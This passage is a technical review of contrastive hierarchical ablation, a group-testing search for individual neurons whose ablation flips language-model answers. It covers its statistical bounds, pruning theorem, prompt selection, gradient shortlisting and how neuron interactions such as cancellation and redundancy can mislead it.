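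By the binomial formula, a neuron that truly flips 10% of the prompts on both slices, half the threshold, has about a 71% chance of getting through by flipping at least seven out of 64 on at least one slice. At a true rate of 5% the chance is about 8%, and at 1% it is negligible. The list should therefore contain few neurons with no real effect, but possibly many with effects well below 20%. How many depends on how common such neurons are and on whether the search reaches them, since it tests a neuron individually only if it has kept every group containing it.

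Showing that a neuron's flip rate is above 20% requires a lower bound instead. With the same 64 prompts and the same 2.5%, this takes at least 20 flips on one slice, a measured rate of 31%. Only the first coordinate in the table qualifies, and the one in layer 12 is one flip short. Sovrano and colleagues describe the upper bound as suitable for permissive screening, and the lower bound, with a correction for the number of neurons tested, as suitable for certification.

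The search's output is therefore best treated as a shortlist. Retesting a hundred neurons on many more prompts takes little compute compared with the search. Sovrano and colleagues already do something close to this in the next stage of their pipeline, where they ablate each listed coordinate on the eligible prompts to learn which prompts it flips.

### The pruning-safety theorem

Sovrano and colleagues' guarantee that CHA reaches every strong neuron rests on three assumptions:

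- Strong neurons are rare among the candidates.
- Every group that contains a strong neuron has a true strength at or above the threshold.
- The upper bounds are valid together. Before testing a group, the researcher assigns it an error probability α_A. Whatever the earlier tests found, the chance that the group's true strength exceeds its upper bound is at most α_A. All these probabilities add up to no more than a total, α_total.

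The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − α_total, the search tests every strong neuron individually.

The proof starts with the chance that a bound fails, meaning that the group's true strength is higher than the bound. By the third assumption, the separate chances of failure add up to at most α_total, so the chance that at least one bound fails is also at most α_total. If no bound fails, every group's upper bound is at least its true strength. By the second assumption, the true strength of any group containing a strong neuron is at least the threshold, so its upper bound is too, and CHA keeps the group. CHA therefore keeps the half containing the neuron after each split, until the neuron is alone.

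This argument doesn't require strong neurons to be rare or effects to be additive, but it depends heavily on the second assumption, which can fail when neurons interact.

The experiments don't meet the third assumption. CHA allows a 5% error probability for each group it tests, so the total error probability grows with the number of tests. It also reuses the same prompts across tests. If those prompts happen to underrepresent the cases where a neuron matters, they will skew the later tests too, but the theorem requires each bound to be reliable whatever the earlier results were.

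In principle, the remedy is to divide the 5% error probability among all the groups the search could test. This would also solve the problem of reused prompts, at least if the prompts were a random sample and the groups were fixed beforehand, because adding up error probabilities doesn't require the tests to be independent. But a layer of Qwen2-1.5B has 1,536 output coordinates, and halving them repeatedly produces a tree of 2 × 1,536 − 1 = 3,071 groups. Each group would get an error probability of only about 0.0016%, with half of that for each slice.

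| Flips out of 64 | Upper bound with 5% for every group | Upper bound with 5% for the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 26% |
| 6 | 19.3% | 33% |

A single flip on either slice would now be enough to keep a group, so CHA could discard almost none. A guarantee covering all 28 layers would raise the bound for zero flips further, to 21%, and the search would have to test every group in the model, which takes nearly twice as many tests as a sweep.

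Increasing the number of prompts to about 200 per slice would return the zero-flip bound for a single layer's tree to 5.7%, but each test would take about three times as much computation. Sovrano and colleagues tried dividing α globally and found the bounds too loose to rule out many groups, so they went back to a fixed 5%. They therefore describe their runs as "confidence-guided empirical pruning" rather than as an application of the theorem.

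The search tests up to 12 groups to reach any one neuron in a layer of 1,536, counting the neuron itself. If each group truly flipped exactly 20% of one slice and the tests were independent, the 1.8% risk per test would add up to about a 20% risk of losing the neuron. This is close to a worst case, since larger groups usually have larger effects.

Reusing the same prompts for every test may reduce the risk. Suppose that ablating a group always flips every prompt that ablating any of its members would flip. If ablating a neuron on its own flips seven prompts, then ablating any group that contains it flips at least those seven, so the search cannot lose that neuron. CHA would therefore return the same neurons as a sweep that used those prompts and the same rule, though both could still misjudge a neuron if the 64 prompts were unrepresentative.

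If CHA misses a neuron that a sweep on the same prompts finds, some group containing that neuron must have flipped fewer prompts than the neuron did alone. A stricter α would make the search discard fewer groups of any kind, but it would not address that problem directly.

### Replacement values in CHA

Sovrano and colleagues repeated the arithmetic search on Qwen2-7B with "mean-donor" replacement, which sets a coordinate to the observed value closest to its average. They did this because the average itself might be a value the model never produces.

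The number of rule-bearing neurons fell from 135 to 50. The rules for the remaining neurons were slightly better on average, with 38% of them predicting the flips well, compared with 30% before. With either method, for every sum the model got right, at least one of the listed neurons flipped the answer when ablated alone. Both methods therefore support the conclusion that a few neurons can disrupt the model's arithmetic, but they produce different lists of those neurons.

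Switching to mean-donor replacement removes almost two thirds of the list, which is surprising because the observed value closest to an average should usually be very near it. However, the switch also discards position information. The main runs use a separate average for each position in the answer, whereas mean-donor replacement uses the observed value closest to one overall average for each coordinate. This loss of position information may explain more of the difference than the use of observed values. Sovrano and colleagues also define a position-wise donor method, and comparing it with the position-wise mean would separate the two explanations.

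The choice between zeros and averages as replacement values seems to matter most when the averages are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two in seven models by measuring how much each kind of ablation reduced accuracy on grammar tests. In five of the models, the units' averages were practically zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same values and their results were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, where the averages often differed from zero, the correlation was only 0.54. Looking at the average activations first is an easy way to see whether the choice is likely to matter.

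Neurons that carry information specific to a prompt may also be less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. Yavuz's units for questions about capital cities mattered only when set to zero. For questions like the one about Scar, Yavuz also chose twelve units in Qwen3-1.7B by their effect when set to zero, but values from another question did about as much damage. Zeroing typically lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and values from another question lowered it by 1.37 times.

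Tests of necessity, such as CHA's, seem less sensitive to the choice of replacement values than tests of sufficiency. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested the same set of components with three kinds of replacement: zeros, averages and values from other inputs. Removing those components gave results that varied by seven percentage points between the three methods. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but in only 3% with values from other inputs. Even a variation of seven points could change CHA's list, because many neurons have flip rates close to the cutoff. With 64 prompts, a change from six flips to seven can move a neuron across it.

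### Intervening only during generation

In the main experiments, CHA intervenes only while the model generates its answer, which saves computation and leaves the model's representation of the prompt unchanged. The flip rate therefore measures whether a neuron matters for producing an answer from a prompt the model has already processed.

The model may already have done much of the work by then. While reading a sum, for example, it may combine information about the two operands and store the result at the prompt's last few positions. Later attention layers can still retrieve that result during generation, even if CHA is now overwriting the coordinates that helped produce it.

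In a third task, HANS, the result depended heavily on whether the intervention covered reading as well as generation. HANS tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another without relying on superficial cues such as shared words. The model compares two sentences but outputs only a short label. When Sovrano and colleagues intervened only during generation, they found no neurons that reliably affected the answers. They then overwrote the coordinates during both reading and generation, and found 29 rule-bearing neurons in Qwen2-7B and 26 in Qwen2-1.5B. They concluded that the behaviour probably depends on how the model processes the input, although the wider intervention cannot distinguish neurons that matter during reading from those that matter while the model produces the label.

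## How are the prompts, the candidate neurons and the splits chosen?

Before CHA tests any group, it needs a set of prompts, a list of candidate neurons and a way to split the list. The prompts come first because the search can only find neurons that matter on those prompts.

### Learning rules that divide the prompts

The arithmetic task covers all pairs of whole numbers up to 299 under four operations, about 359,000 sums. Each group test uses at most 128 of them, 64 per slice, so a random sample could easily miss a neuron that handles an uncommon kind of sum. Suppose a neuron matters for only 5% of sums, and ablating it flips 40% of those. In a random sample of 64 sums, ablating it would flip one or two, and CHA would discard the neuron. If a rule filled one slice with only sums from that 5%, ablating the neuron would flip about 26 of the 64.

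To find such rules, Sovrano and colleagues start from true-or-false descriptions of a prompt and the model's answer, such as "the result is between 175 and 200". They write some of these by hand and use a language model to generate more from batches of successes and failures. They then drop near-duplicates and descriptions that do little to separate successes from failures.

A program called RuleSHAP turns the remaining descriptions into if–then rules. It trains a large set of decision trees to predict whether the model will succeed, and uses the paths through the trees as candidate rules. Sovrano and colleagues use the five best rules per model for arithmetic and only the best one for the other tasks.

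They judge rules by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The same score later measures how well a rule predicts which prompts a neuron's ablation will flip. If a neuron flips 20 prompts out of 100, and a rule predicts 20 flips and gets 16 of them right, its MCC is 0.75. Always predicting "no flip" would be correct on 80 of the 100 prompts, but by convention its MCC is 0.

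A rule may apply to thousands of prompts, so Sovrano and colleagues select a few dozen for each slice. They take the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, compress it to 32 numbers, and repeatedly add the prompt farthest from those already selected. This spreads the selection over many kinds of prompt, but it gives unusual prompts more weight than they have in the full set. A neuron's flip rate on the selected prompts may therefore differ from its flip rate on typical ones. They also pair each prompt that satisfies the rule with a similar one that doesn't, so that the two slices differ in little else.

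### Do the rules help?

Sovrano and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the prompts. The first used the learned rules and the varied selection. The second used no rules and divided the prompts by clustering the model's internal states. The third used the learned rules but selected prompts at random. The fourth used deliberately false rules, learned after shuffling the success and failure labels. The counts below are totals over three models and two tasks. A neuron counts as well predicted if a rule predicts its flips with an MCC of at least 0.70 on held-out prompts, which were not used to find the neuron.

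| Division of the prompts | Selection | Rule-bearing neurons | Well predicted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | Varied | 1,486 | 399 | 27% |
| Clustering only | Varied | 1,211 | 342 | 28% |
| Learned rules | Random | 1,170 | 258 | 22% |
| False rules | Varied | 242 | 124 | 51% |

The choice of prompts affected the results more than the method used to divide them. When learned rules divided the prompts, a varied selection produced 141 more well-predicted neurons than a random one. Replacing clustering with learned rules added only 57 when the selection was already varied.

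In another version of the paper, with different counts, Sovrano and colleagues tested these differences statistically. Learned rules with varied prompts did significantly better than random selection (p = 0.010) and false rules (p = 0.013), but not significantly better than clustering (p = 0.24). The tests used counts at several MCC thresholds from the same few runs. These counts aren't independent, so even the two significant p-values are probably too low.

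Learned rules also lose their advantage on HANS, the sentence-comparison task. In Qwen2-7B, clustering produced 33 rule-bearing neurons, compared with 29 for learned rules, 28 for learned rules with random prompts, and 26 for false rules. Learned rules therefore seem helpful for some tasks but not essential.

None of these counts directly measures how well the search finds strong neurons. That would require an exhaustive sweep for each condition, to show which strong neurons the search missed. A longer list could contain more strong neurons, or more weak ones that passed CHA's lenient cutoff. The share of well-predicted neurons is highest with false rules, so the learned rules do better only in producing a longer list.

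A neuron also counts only if the available descriptions can be used to predict when it matters. In GPT-J, the jailbreak search listed 945 neurons, but only 28 had rules that predicted well on held-out prompts. When Sovrano and colleagues built and scored the rules on all the eligible prompts, 616 did. GPT-J produces harmful content on only 2.7% of the attack prompts, so there were few successes to learn or test a rule on.

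The false rules reduced the number of rule-bearing neurons by more than 80%, which shows that a bad division can do a lot of harm. One likely reason is that a meaningless rule mixes the prompts where a specialised neuron matters with many where it doesn't. But the division also affects the gradient scores that CHA uses to choose and group its candidates, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from the prompts.

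### Shortlisting neurons with gradients

Sovrano and colleagues choose the candidates using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) to score the connections between parts of a model. CHA uses the scores EAP-IG gives to individual MLP-output coordinates.

The simpler method behind it estimates the effect of replacing a neuron's value without actually replacing it:

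estimated effect = (replacement value − current value) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the output measure changes as the neuron's value changes. A single backward pass, which works back through the network from the output, calculates the slopes for all the neurons.

The estimate fails when the slope at the current value is unrepresentative. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes the typical case, saturation, in which a fully active neuron can have a slope near zero even though the output depends on it. Suppose the output rises by 1 as a neuron's value goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Replacing a current value of 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

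EAP-IG averages the slopes at several points between the two values. At 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, which average one third. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1, the correct answer. In real networks the result is still an approximation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared the circuits (sets of connections meant to account for a behaviour) that different methods identified. On many tasks, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than the simpler method's, but exact patching sometimes did better than both.

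The main advantage is speed, because the number of passes doesn't grow with the size of the model, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) points out. With 20 points per pair and up to 128 pairs of prompts, scoring every coordinate takes up to about 2,600 forward and backward passes, compared with up to 5.5 million runs for a sweep of Qwen2-1.5B.

However, the score and the ablation measure different things. EAP-IG compares a prompt that satisfies the rule with a similar one that doesn't, whereas CHA replaces a coordinate with its average. Suppose a coordinate takes one value for addition and another for multiplication. If both prompts in a pair are additions, the coordinate barely differs between them and gets a score near zero, but replacing it with an average over all operations could still make the answer wrong.

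### Did the shortlist remove anything?

In the main arithmetic runs on Qwen2-1.5B, shortlisting removed no candidates. The model has 28 layers with 1,536 output coordinates each, for a total of 43,008, which is the number of candidates Sovrano and colleagues report keeping. Their default limit was 100,000 entries, and every coordinate had a nonzero score.

The same limit would exclude some candidates from the larger models. Qwen2-7B has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 output coordinates and GPT-J has 28 × 4,096 = 114,688, so at least 352 and 14,688 candidates, respectively, would be left out. More would be left out if the list also included other parts of the model, such as attention heads. Sovrano and colleagues remove those parts before the search and state that their recall figures apply only to the remaining candidates.

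They also varied the length of the list for Qwen2-1.5B:

| Entries on the list | Rule-bearing neurons | Well predicted on all eligible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 24 | 6 |
| 43,000 | 37 | 10 |
| 80,000 | 34 | 10 |

The model doesn't have 80,000 output coordinates, so the longest list can have added few or no usable candidates. The drop from 37 to 34 is probably a rough measure of how much the count varies for other reasons.

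Cutting the list to 25,000 removed at least 42% of the coordinates and 35% of the rule-bearing neurons. EAP-IG left 24 of the 37 rule-bearing neurons, while removing 42% of the coordinates at random would have left about 21. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. This one experiment gives little reason to drop a neuron because its score is low. The scores also differ from exact ablation on which neurons matter most.

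Shortening the list also saves little in a group search. With 40 strong neurons, halving the list saves only 80 of about 900 tests in the ideal case. Unless the scores are very reliable, it seems better to keep the full list.

### Dividing the neurons into groups

CHA first divides the coordinates within each layer by the sign of their EAP-IG score, then starts halving them. The Hierarchical method of Kramár and colleagues instead shuffles all the neurons across layers and token positions before forming its blocks.

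The grouping affects the number of tests because strong neurons that are close together take fewer tests to find. Suppose 16 of 1,024 neurons are strong, and a group tests positive exactly when it contains at least one of them.

| Position of the 16 strong neurons | Tests |
|---|---|
| All in the same group of 16 | 43 |
| Random | about 200 on average |
| As far apart as possible | 223 |
| Any position, with a sweep | 1,024 |

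A perfect grouping would need about a fifth as many tests as a random one. A bad grouping wouldn't need many more tests than a random one, since random positions are already close to the worst case. But in a real network, the grouping also affects whether a group containing a strong neuron tests positive.

There is almost no direct evidence about which grouping works best. Sovrano and colleagues vary the threshold, the prompts, the length of the list and the replacement values, but they don't compare different ways of splitting. A fair comparison would search the same layer on the same prompts, changing only the grouping each time, and check each result against a sweep. For now, the arguments for each grouping are based mostly on how transformers work.

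Splitting the neurons by layer can save tests if the strong ones are concentrated in a few layers. If 40 strong neurons in Qwen2-1.5B were divided equally between two layers, the search would need at most about 600 tests, compared with about 900 if they were spread across the model. This assumes that each of the other 26 layers tests negative as a whole. Testing a whole layer replaces everything its MLP contributes during generation, so many small effects could add up to a positive result.

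Searching by layer also makes group effects easier to interpret. A layer computes all its output coordinates at a given token position in parallel, so overwriting one doesn't change the others at that position. But overwriting a coordinate in an early layer can change coordinates in later layers, and a group that also contains those later coordinates would overwrite the changes.

Splitting by sign should separate many of the neurons whose effects would otherwise cancel out. It adds almost no work if the two parts are similar in size, which they seem to be. In Qwen2-7B, four exact halvings of a layer would produce groups of 224 coordinates, and Sovrano and colleagues report groups of 231 and 237 at that depth.

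But the sign of the score may not match the direction of the ablation's effect. Suppose a coordinate's value is 2, its value on the paired prompt is 3 and its average is 0. EAP-IG estimates the effect of raising the value to 3, whereas CHA lowers it to 0. These changes may well push the output in opposite directions. A neuron can also help on some prompts and hurt on others, so no single sign describes its effect.

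A researcher could group neurons by similarity, putting together those that tend to be active on the same prompts. If these neurons also flip the same prompts, the strong ones would be close together and the search would need fewer tests. Measuring activity takes only ordinary runs of the model, but neurons with similar activity can have very different effects on the output. The researcher could also group neurons by the absolute size of their gradient scores, though the results with the shorter list suggest this would be a weak guide to strength.

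**Random grouping** requires no assumptions about which neurons belong together, and the researcher can repeat it with a new shuffle. If a search had a one-in-four chance of missing a neuron because other members of its groups hid its effect, two searches with independent shuffles would both miss it about one time in sixteen, but would take twice as much computation. Repeating the search would help much less if almost any large group would hide the neuron's effect.

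## How can interactions between neurons mislead the search?

Two neurons interact when the effect of replacing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. The size of the interaction is

I({i, j}) − I({i}) − I({j})

The interaction is also the amount by which one neuron's effect changes once the other has been replaced. In the Eiffel Tower example, replacing each neuron separately changed the log probability of "Paris" by −0.26 and −0.15, and replacing both changed it by −0.93, so the interaction was −0.52. Replacing only the second neuron lowered the log probability by 0.15, but replacing it after the first lowered it by a further 0.67.

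With three neurons, the pairwise interactions may not account for everything. The remainder is the three-way interaction:

I({i, j, k}) − I({i, j}) − I({i, k}) − I({j, k}) + I({i}) + I({j}) + I({k})

For a set T of any size, the interaction is

Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) I(A), summing over every subset A of T

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) both use this formula to break down a group's effect into the sum of its members' separate effects and the interactions of every pair, triple and larger subset. A group of 12 neurons already has 4,083 interaction terms, so calculating them all is impractical for the groups in a real search.

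### What the search does with different pairs

The examples in this table use 100 prompts that the model answers correctly and a threshold of 20 flips.

| Pattern | Flips, first neuron | Flips, second neuron | Flips, both | Interaction | Strong neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 40 | 40 | 50 | −30 | Both |
| Dominance | 90 | 5 | 91 | −4 | The first, which is the only one |
| Cancellation | 40 | 0 | 0 | −40 | None, though the first is strong |
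| Vanishing effect | 40 | 40 | 0 | −80 | None, though both are strong |
| Redundancy | 2 | 2 | 60 | +56 | None, and neither is strong |

In the overlap example, each neuron flips 40 prompts and 30 of those are shared, so the pair flips 50. The search keeps the pair, tests each neuron and finds both. But we can't infer much about a group's members from the size of its effect, because 50 flips could also come from one neuron or from ten that flip five prompts each. Overlap also means that the search can't measure one half of a group and subtract to get the effect of the other half. Subtracting the first neuron's 40 flips from the pair's 50 would leave 10 for the second, which would put a strong neuron below the threshold.

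Sovrano and colleagues found a clear case of overlap in layer 26 of Qwen2-7B. Two output coordinates, each on its own, flipped 46% and 57% of the prompts in one slice, while a group of 860 that contained both flipped 61%. If the group flipped every prompt that either coordinate flips, then both coordinates must flip the same prompts in at least 42% of the slice. They also list a smaller group from the same layer as an example of overlap, but its effects look additive, since two of its members flipped 19% and 21% of one slice and the whole group flipped 40%.

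Dominance is the easiest case for the search. Any group that contains the neuron with 90 flips is far above the threshold, so the search keeps splitting until it isolates that neuron. The layer 4 coordinate that flips nearly every sum in Qwen2-7B is an example. The search doesn't miss a weaker neuron in the same group either, because once a split separates the two, it tests each half on its own.

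Neurons with opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose replacing one neuron lowers the right answer's margin by 2 logits and replacing another raises it by 2. The search discards both, even though their interaction in the margin is zero. Only the flip counts show an interaction. If 40 prompts have margins below 2, replacing the first neuron alone flips those 40, replacing the second alone flips none, and replacing both flips none. CHA's choice of prompts with the same starting outcome doesn't help, because the two changes offset each other within each prompt, before anyone scores the answer.

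A neuron's effect can also disappear in a group test when no other neuron has an opposing effect. Suppose some units in a later layer become active when two neurons have different values, and push the model towards a wrong answer. Both neurons normally have the value 3. Replacing either one with its average of 0 makes them differ and flips the answer on 40 prompts, but replacing both keeps them equal and flips none. A sweep would find two strong neurons, while the search would discard both after one test of the pair.

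When two neurons are redundant, either can produce the behaviour alone, so only replacing both does much damage. The search keeps the pair, splits it, finds each neuron below the threshold and returns nothing. A sweep of single neurons would return nothing too, so this doesn't count against the search's recall. But the search also measures the pair's large joint effect, which a sweep would never reveal, and then discards it.

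In a well-known example, GPT-2 small should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three lowers the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. They also prove that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and gradient in the unaltered model and no effect when ablated alone, so no score based on those three measurements can distinguish them.

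### When it is safe to discard a group

The pruning theorem assumes that every group containing a strong neuron is at or above the threshold. Cancellation and vanishing effects can violate this assumption, but redundancy doesn't, because the members of a redundant pair aren't strong by the search's definition.

The assumption always holds if effects are monotone, meaning that adding neurons to a group never reduces its effect, but the search can work without monotonicity. For example, if a neuron flips 40% of the prompts alone and its group flips only 25%, the group still passes a 20% threshold, so the search continues towards that neuron.

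Real models can be far from monotone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced attention heads in GPT-2 small with their values from prompts that had no repeated name. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the difference between the two names' logits by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller group had the larger effect on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads normally help, since replacing them alone lowered the difference by 1.44. Once the circuit had been replaced, however, they favoured the wrong name, and replacing them as well raised the difference by 1.08. A search that started from all 144 heads and required a drop of at least 4 would have stopped after one test.

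That experiment used attention heads from every layer, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens among output coordinates within one layer. The arithmetic data contain at least one tiny violation. In layer 4, the dominant coordinate by itself flipped 100% of one slice, while a group of 238 containing it flipped 99%. The difference is about one prompt in 64 and didn't affect the search.

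Even when effects are monotone, the search can need many tests. Suppose that no single neuron flips any prompt, but any two together flip every prompt. Effects never shrink as groups grow, so pruning is safe, but every group of two or more tests positive. In a layer of 1,536 coordinates, the search would run 3,071 tests, about twice as many as a sweep, and return an empty list. To keep the number of tests low, groups *without* strong neurons must also test negative, a condition Sovrano and colleagues call separation.

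### The union-of-flips model

Sovrano and colleagues suggest a simple model in which effects are monotone. A group flips a prompt whenever at least one of its members would flip that prompt alone. If F_j is the set of prompts that neuron j flips, then

number of flips for group A = size of the union of F_j over all neurons j in A

The interaction between two neurons is then minus the number of prompts that both flip, as in the overlap example. This is never positive, so the model excludes redundancy. The model also excludes cancellation and vanishing effects, because a prompt that one member flips stays flipped whatever else is in the group. A group's flip rate is at least that of its strongest member and at most the sum of its members' rates, so if a pair flips 60 prompts, at least one of the two flips 30 or more.

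A researcher can check the model directly by comparing the prompts a group flips with those its members flip alone. One kind of failure occurs when a group flips a prompt that no member can flip alone. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, Yavuz needed at least four of the twelve hidden units to change the answer "Scar" to "Simba". This kind of failure only adds tests. If each replacement lowers the margin and the reductions add up, a larger group still flips every prompt that a smaller group within it flips, so pruning remains safe. Pruning becomes unsafe when a group leaves a prompt unchanged although one of its members would flip it alone.

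### Overtopping

The hypothesis behind contrastive hierarchical ablation is that a few strong neurons remain visible in large groups, outweigh the weaker members and flip many of the same prompts. Sovrano and colleagues call this pattern overtopping. They measure it by taking the strongest subgroup with at most m members and dividing its strength by that of the whole group:

dominance = (largest strength of any subgroup of A with at most m members) / (strength of A)

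With m = 1, the group of 238 in layer 4 has a ratio of about 1. A group of 237 in layer 12, from the search for neurons that turn wrong answers into right ones, has a ratio of about 0.8. The group of 231 in layer 26 has a ratio of only about 0.5, but the search still found both responsible coordinates.

A high ratio doesn't make pruning safe unless the group's absolute strength also stays above the threshold. For example, if a neuron flips 30% of the prompts and its group flips only 15%, the ratio is 2, which easily meets the formal definition of overtopping. But a search with a 20% threshold would discard the group, even with exact measurements.

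Sovrano and colleagues found overtopping less reliable when they looked for ablations that turn failures into successes, and their search missed more neurons. They observe that large groups can have weak effects even when single neurons have clear ones. This is likely because the damage from ablating several neurons accumulates, while the repairs don't. Suppose ablating one coordinate corrects 30% of the wrong sums, but its group also contains a coordinate that the model can hardly do arithmetic without. Ablating the whole group will then correct almost none of those sums. That second coordinate would make the group easier to find in a search for neurons whose ablation breaks correct answers.

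### Sources of interaction

The residual stream is a sum, so two coordinates from the same layer and token position can interact only through what later layers do with that sum. For a smooth output measure L, calculus gives

interaction = (change in neuron i) × (change in neuron j) × (average mixed second derivative of L)

The last factor is how much the slope for one neuron changes as the other neuron's value changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a similar formula for a component and everything that bypasses it. Halving the changes to both neurons roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter. Replacement values close to the originals should therefore produce fewer surprises, and they also produce fewer flips.

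This kind of interaction disappears if the later computation is linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, and in 99 of them the interaction was effectively zero for every component they tested. Researchers often use such models to test circuit-finding methods, but a group search could look much more reliable on them than it would on a trained language model.

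Normalisation is one source of nonlinearity. Before most layers, a transformer divides the stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the stream has a component of 4 in the direction of the right answer and 3 in another direction, so its length is 5 and the normalised signal is 4/5 = 0.8. Two neurons each contribute 2 of the 4. Removing one lowers the signal only to 2/√13, or about 0.55, because the stream also gets shorter. That is a drop of about 0.25, whereas removing both lowers the signal by 0.8, to 0.

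Rushing and Nanda (2024) isolated this mechanism in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by studying a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. The last MLP layer runs in parallel with that head, so only the final normalisation could respond to the head's removal. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the change in scaling amplified the rest of the signal in 91% of cases when they replaced its output with values from other inputs, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

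Softmax produces a similar pattern in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by 8, and two neurons each contribute 4 to that difference. The higher-scoring token gets 99.97% of the attention. Removing one neuron lowers that to 98.2%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. Almost all of the joint effect comes from the interaction, so a researcher who tested each neuron alone would see little effect.

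The hidden units of later MLP layers can produce overlap instead. Many recent models use gated units, which multiply two numbers computed from the stream. If each number is 3 and depends on a different neuron, the product is 9, and removing either neuron or both reduces it to 0. Each of these three removals has an effect of −9, so the interaction is +9.

Later layers may also compensate for what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this during factual recall and warned that ranking components by their total effect gives a distorted picture of the intact network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along, rather than switching on when something breaks. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons carried about half of the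 signal for the right verdict. Other neurons opposed that signal roughly in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition. In Gemma-2-9B, one hidden unit in layer 38 switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it as they disturbed the main neurons more strongly. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

If compensation is proportional, interactions depend heavily on whether a group spans several layers. Suppose an early neuron adds 1 to the margin and a later one subtracts half of whatever the early one adds, for a total of 0.5. Setting the early neuron to zero lowers the margin to 0, setting the later one to zero raises it to 1, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The separate effects are −0.5 and +0.5, which sum to 0, but the joint effect is −0.5, so the interaction is −0.5 even though every step is linear.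 A search that shuffles neurons across layers can put such a pair in the same group, whereas CHA never does because it searches each layer separately. Two neurons in the same layer would each have their effect halved, but their joint effect would still equal the sum of their separate effects.

### Preventing cancellation

CHA tries to prevent cancellation by first splitting each layer by the sign of a gradient score, but the sign of a neuron's effect can depend on what else is in the group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing one backup head in the intact GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 0.36, which means the head was hurting performance on the task. After they replaced the main name-copying heads, replacing the same backup head lowered the difference by 0.24. A sign measured in the intact model would have put this head on the wrong side of the split. Splitting by sign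 also doesn't help with the two coordinates that matter only when they differ, because both have effects in the same direction.

Repeating the search with new random groupings doesn't help if the first group is always the whole layer and that group tests negative. The remedy is to start with smaller groups. Suppose a layer of 1,536 coordinates contains ten that would each hide the effect of a particular strong neuron when tested in the same group. If the search starts with 16 random groups of 96, the strong neuron has about a 47% chance of sharing its group with at least one of them. With four independent shuffles, the chance that it does so every time is about 5%.

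Averaging over many random groups is another option. Kramár and colleagues describe a method called subsampling, which includes each neuron in a group with probability p. It estimates a neuron's effect as the average effect of the groups that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. If only pairs interact, the expected result is

I({n}) + p × (sum of n's interactions with all other neurons)

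The other neurons' separate effects average out, but the interactions bias the estimate. If a neuron's interactions sum to −30 and p is 1%, the estimate is off by −0.3. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each neuron then appears in fewer groups, so an equally precise estimate needs more tests.

Some group-testing designs also allow for inhibitors, which are items that cancel the effect of defective ones. Bui and colleagues cite a random design that can find d defective items despite h inhibitors among n items, with on the order of (d + h) log n tests. The groups have to be small enough that many of them contain a defective item and no inhibitor. Suppose 40 of the 43,008 coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B are strong and 400 act as inhibitors. A strong neuron has roughly a 40% chance of avoiding every inhibitor in random groups of about 98 coordinates, but almost no chance in random groups as large as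 a layer. By the formula, the search would need about eleven times as many tests as it would without inhibitors.

These designs usually assume that one inhibitor cancels any number of defective items, and that the researcher knows the maximum number of each. But a neuron may offset only part of another's effect, and only on some prompts. Bui and colleagues introduce "hybrid" items that can act as either defectives or inhibitors, but leave the exact conditions for future work. Their framework has more than seven million variants, and choosing the right one would require knowing a good deal about how the neurons interact.

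### Finding neurons that matter only together

The search would preserve evidence of redundancy if it reported any group that tests positive when both its halves test negative, instead of returning nothing. This needs no extra tests, but the reported group may be huge. Two redundant neurons placed at random in a layer of 1,536 have about a 50% chance of ending up in different halves at the first split. If they do, the smallest group containing both is the whole layer. And if each half also contains an unrelated strong neuron, both halves test positive and the search does not detect the pair.

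The researcher can shrink a reported group by removing neurons as long as the rest stays above the threshold. If effects aren't monotone, the group may not be the smallest possible even when no single neuron can be removed, because removing two together might still leave the rest above the threshold. Yavuz initially checked only single removals and later corrected the procedure to rule out every smaller subset, which was feasible because each group had only twelve neurons.

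A minimal group may be only one of several sets of neurons that can change the answer equally well. Yavuz looked for pairs of minimal groups with no neurons in common that could each flip the answer. Among questions where all twelve units together could flip the answer, such pairs existed for three of ten in Qwen3-1.7B, seven of ten in Llama-3.2-1B and seven of eight in Gemma-3-1B. They were more common when the model's original margin was small.

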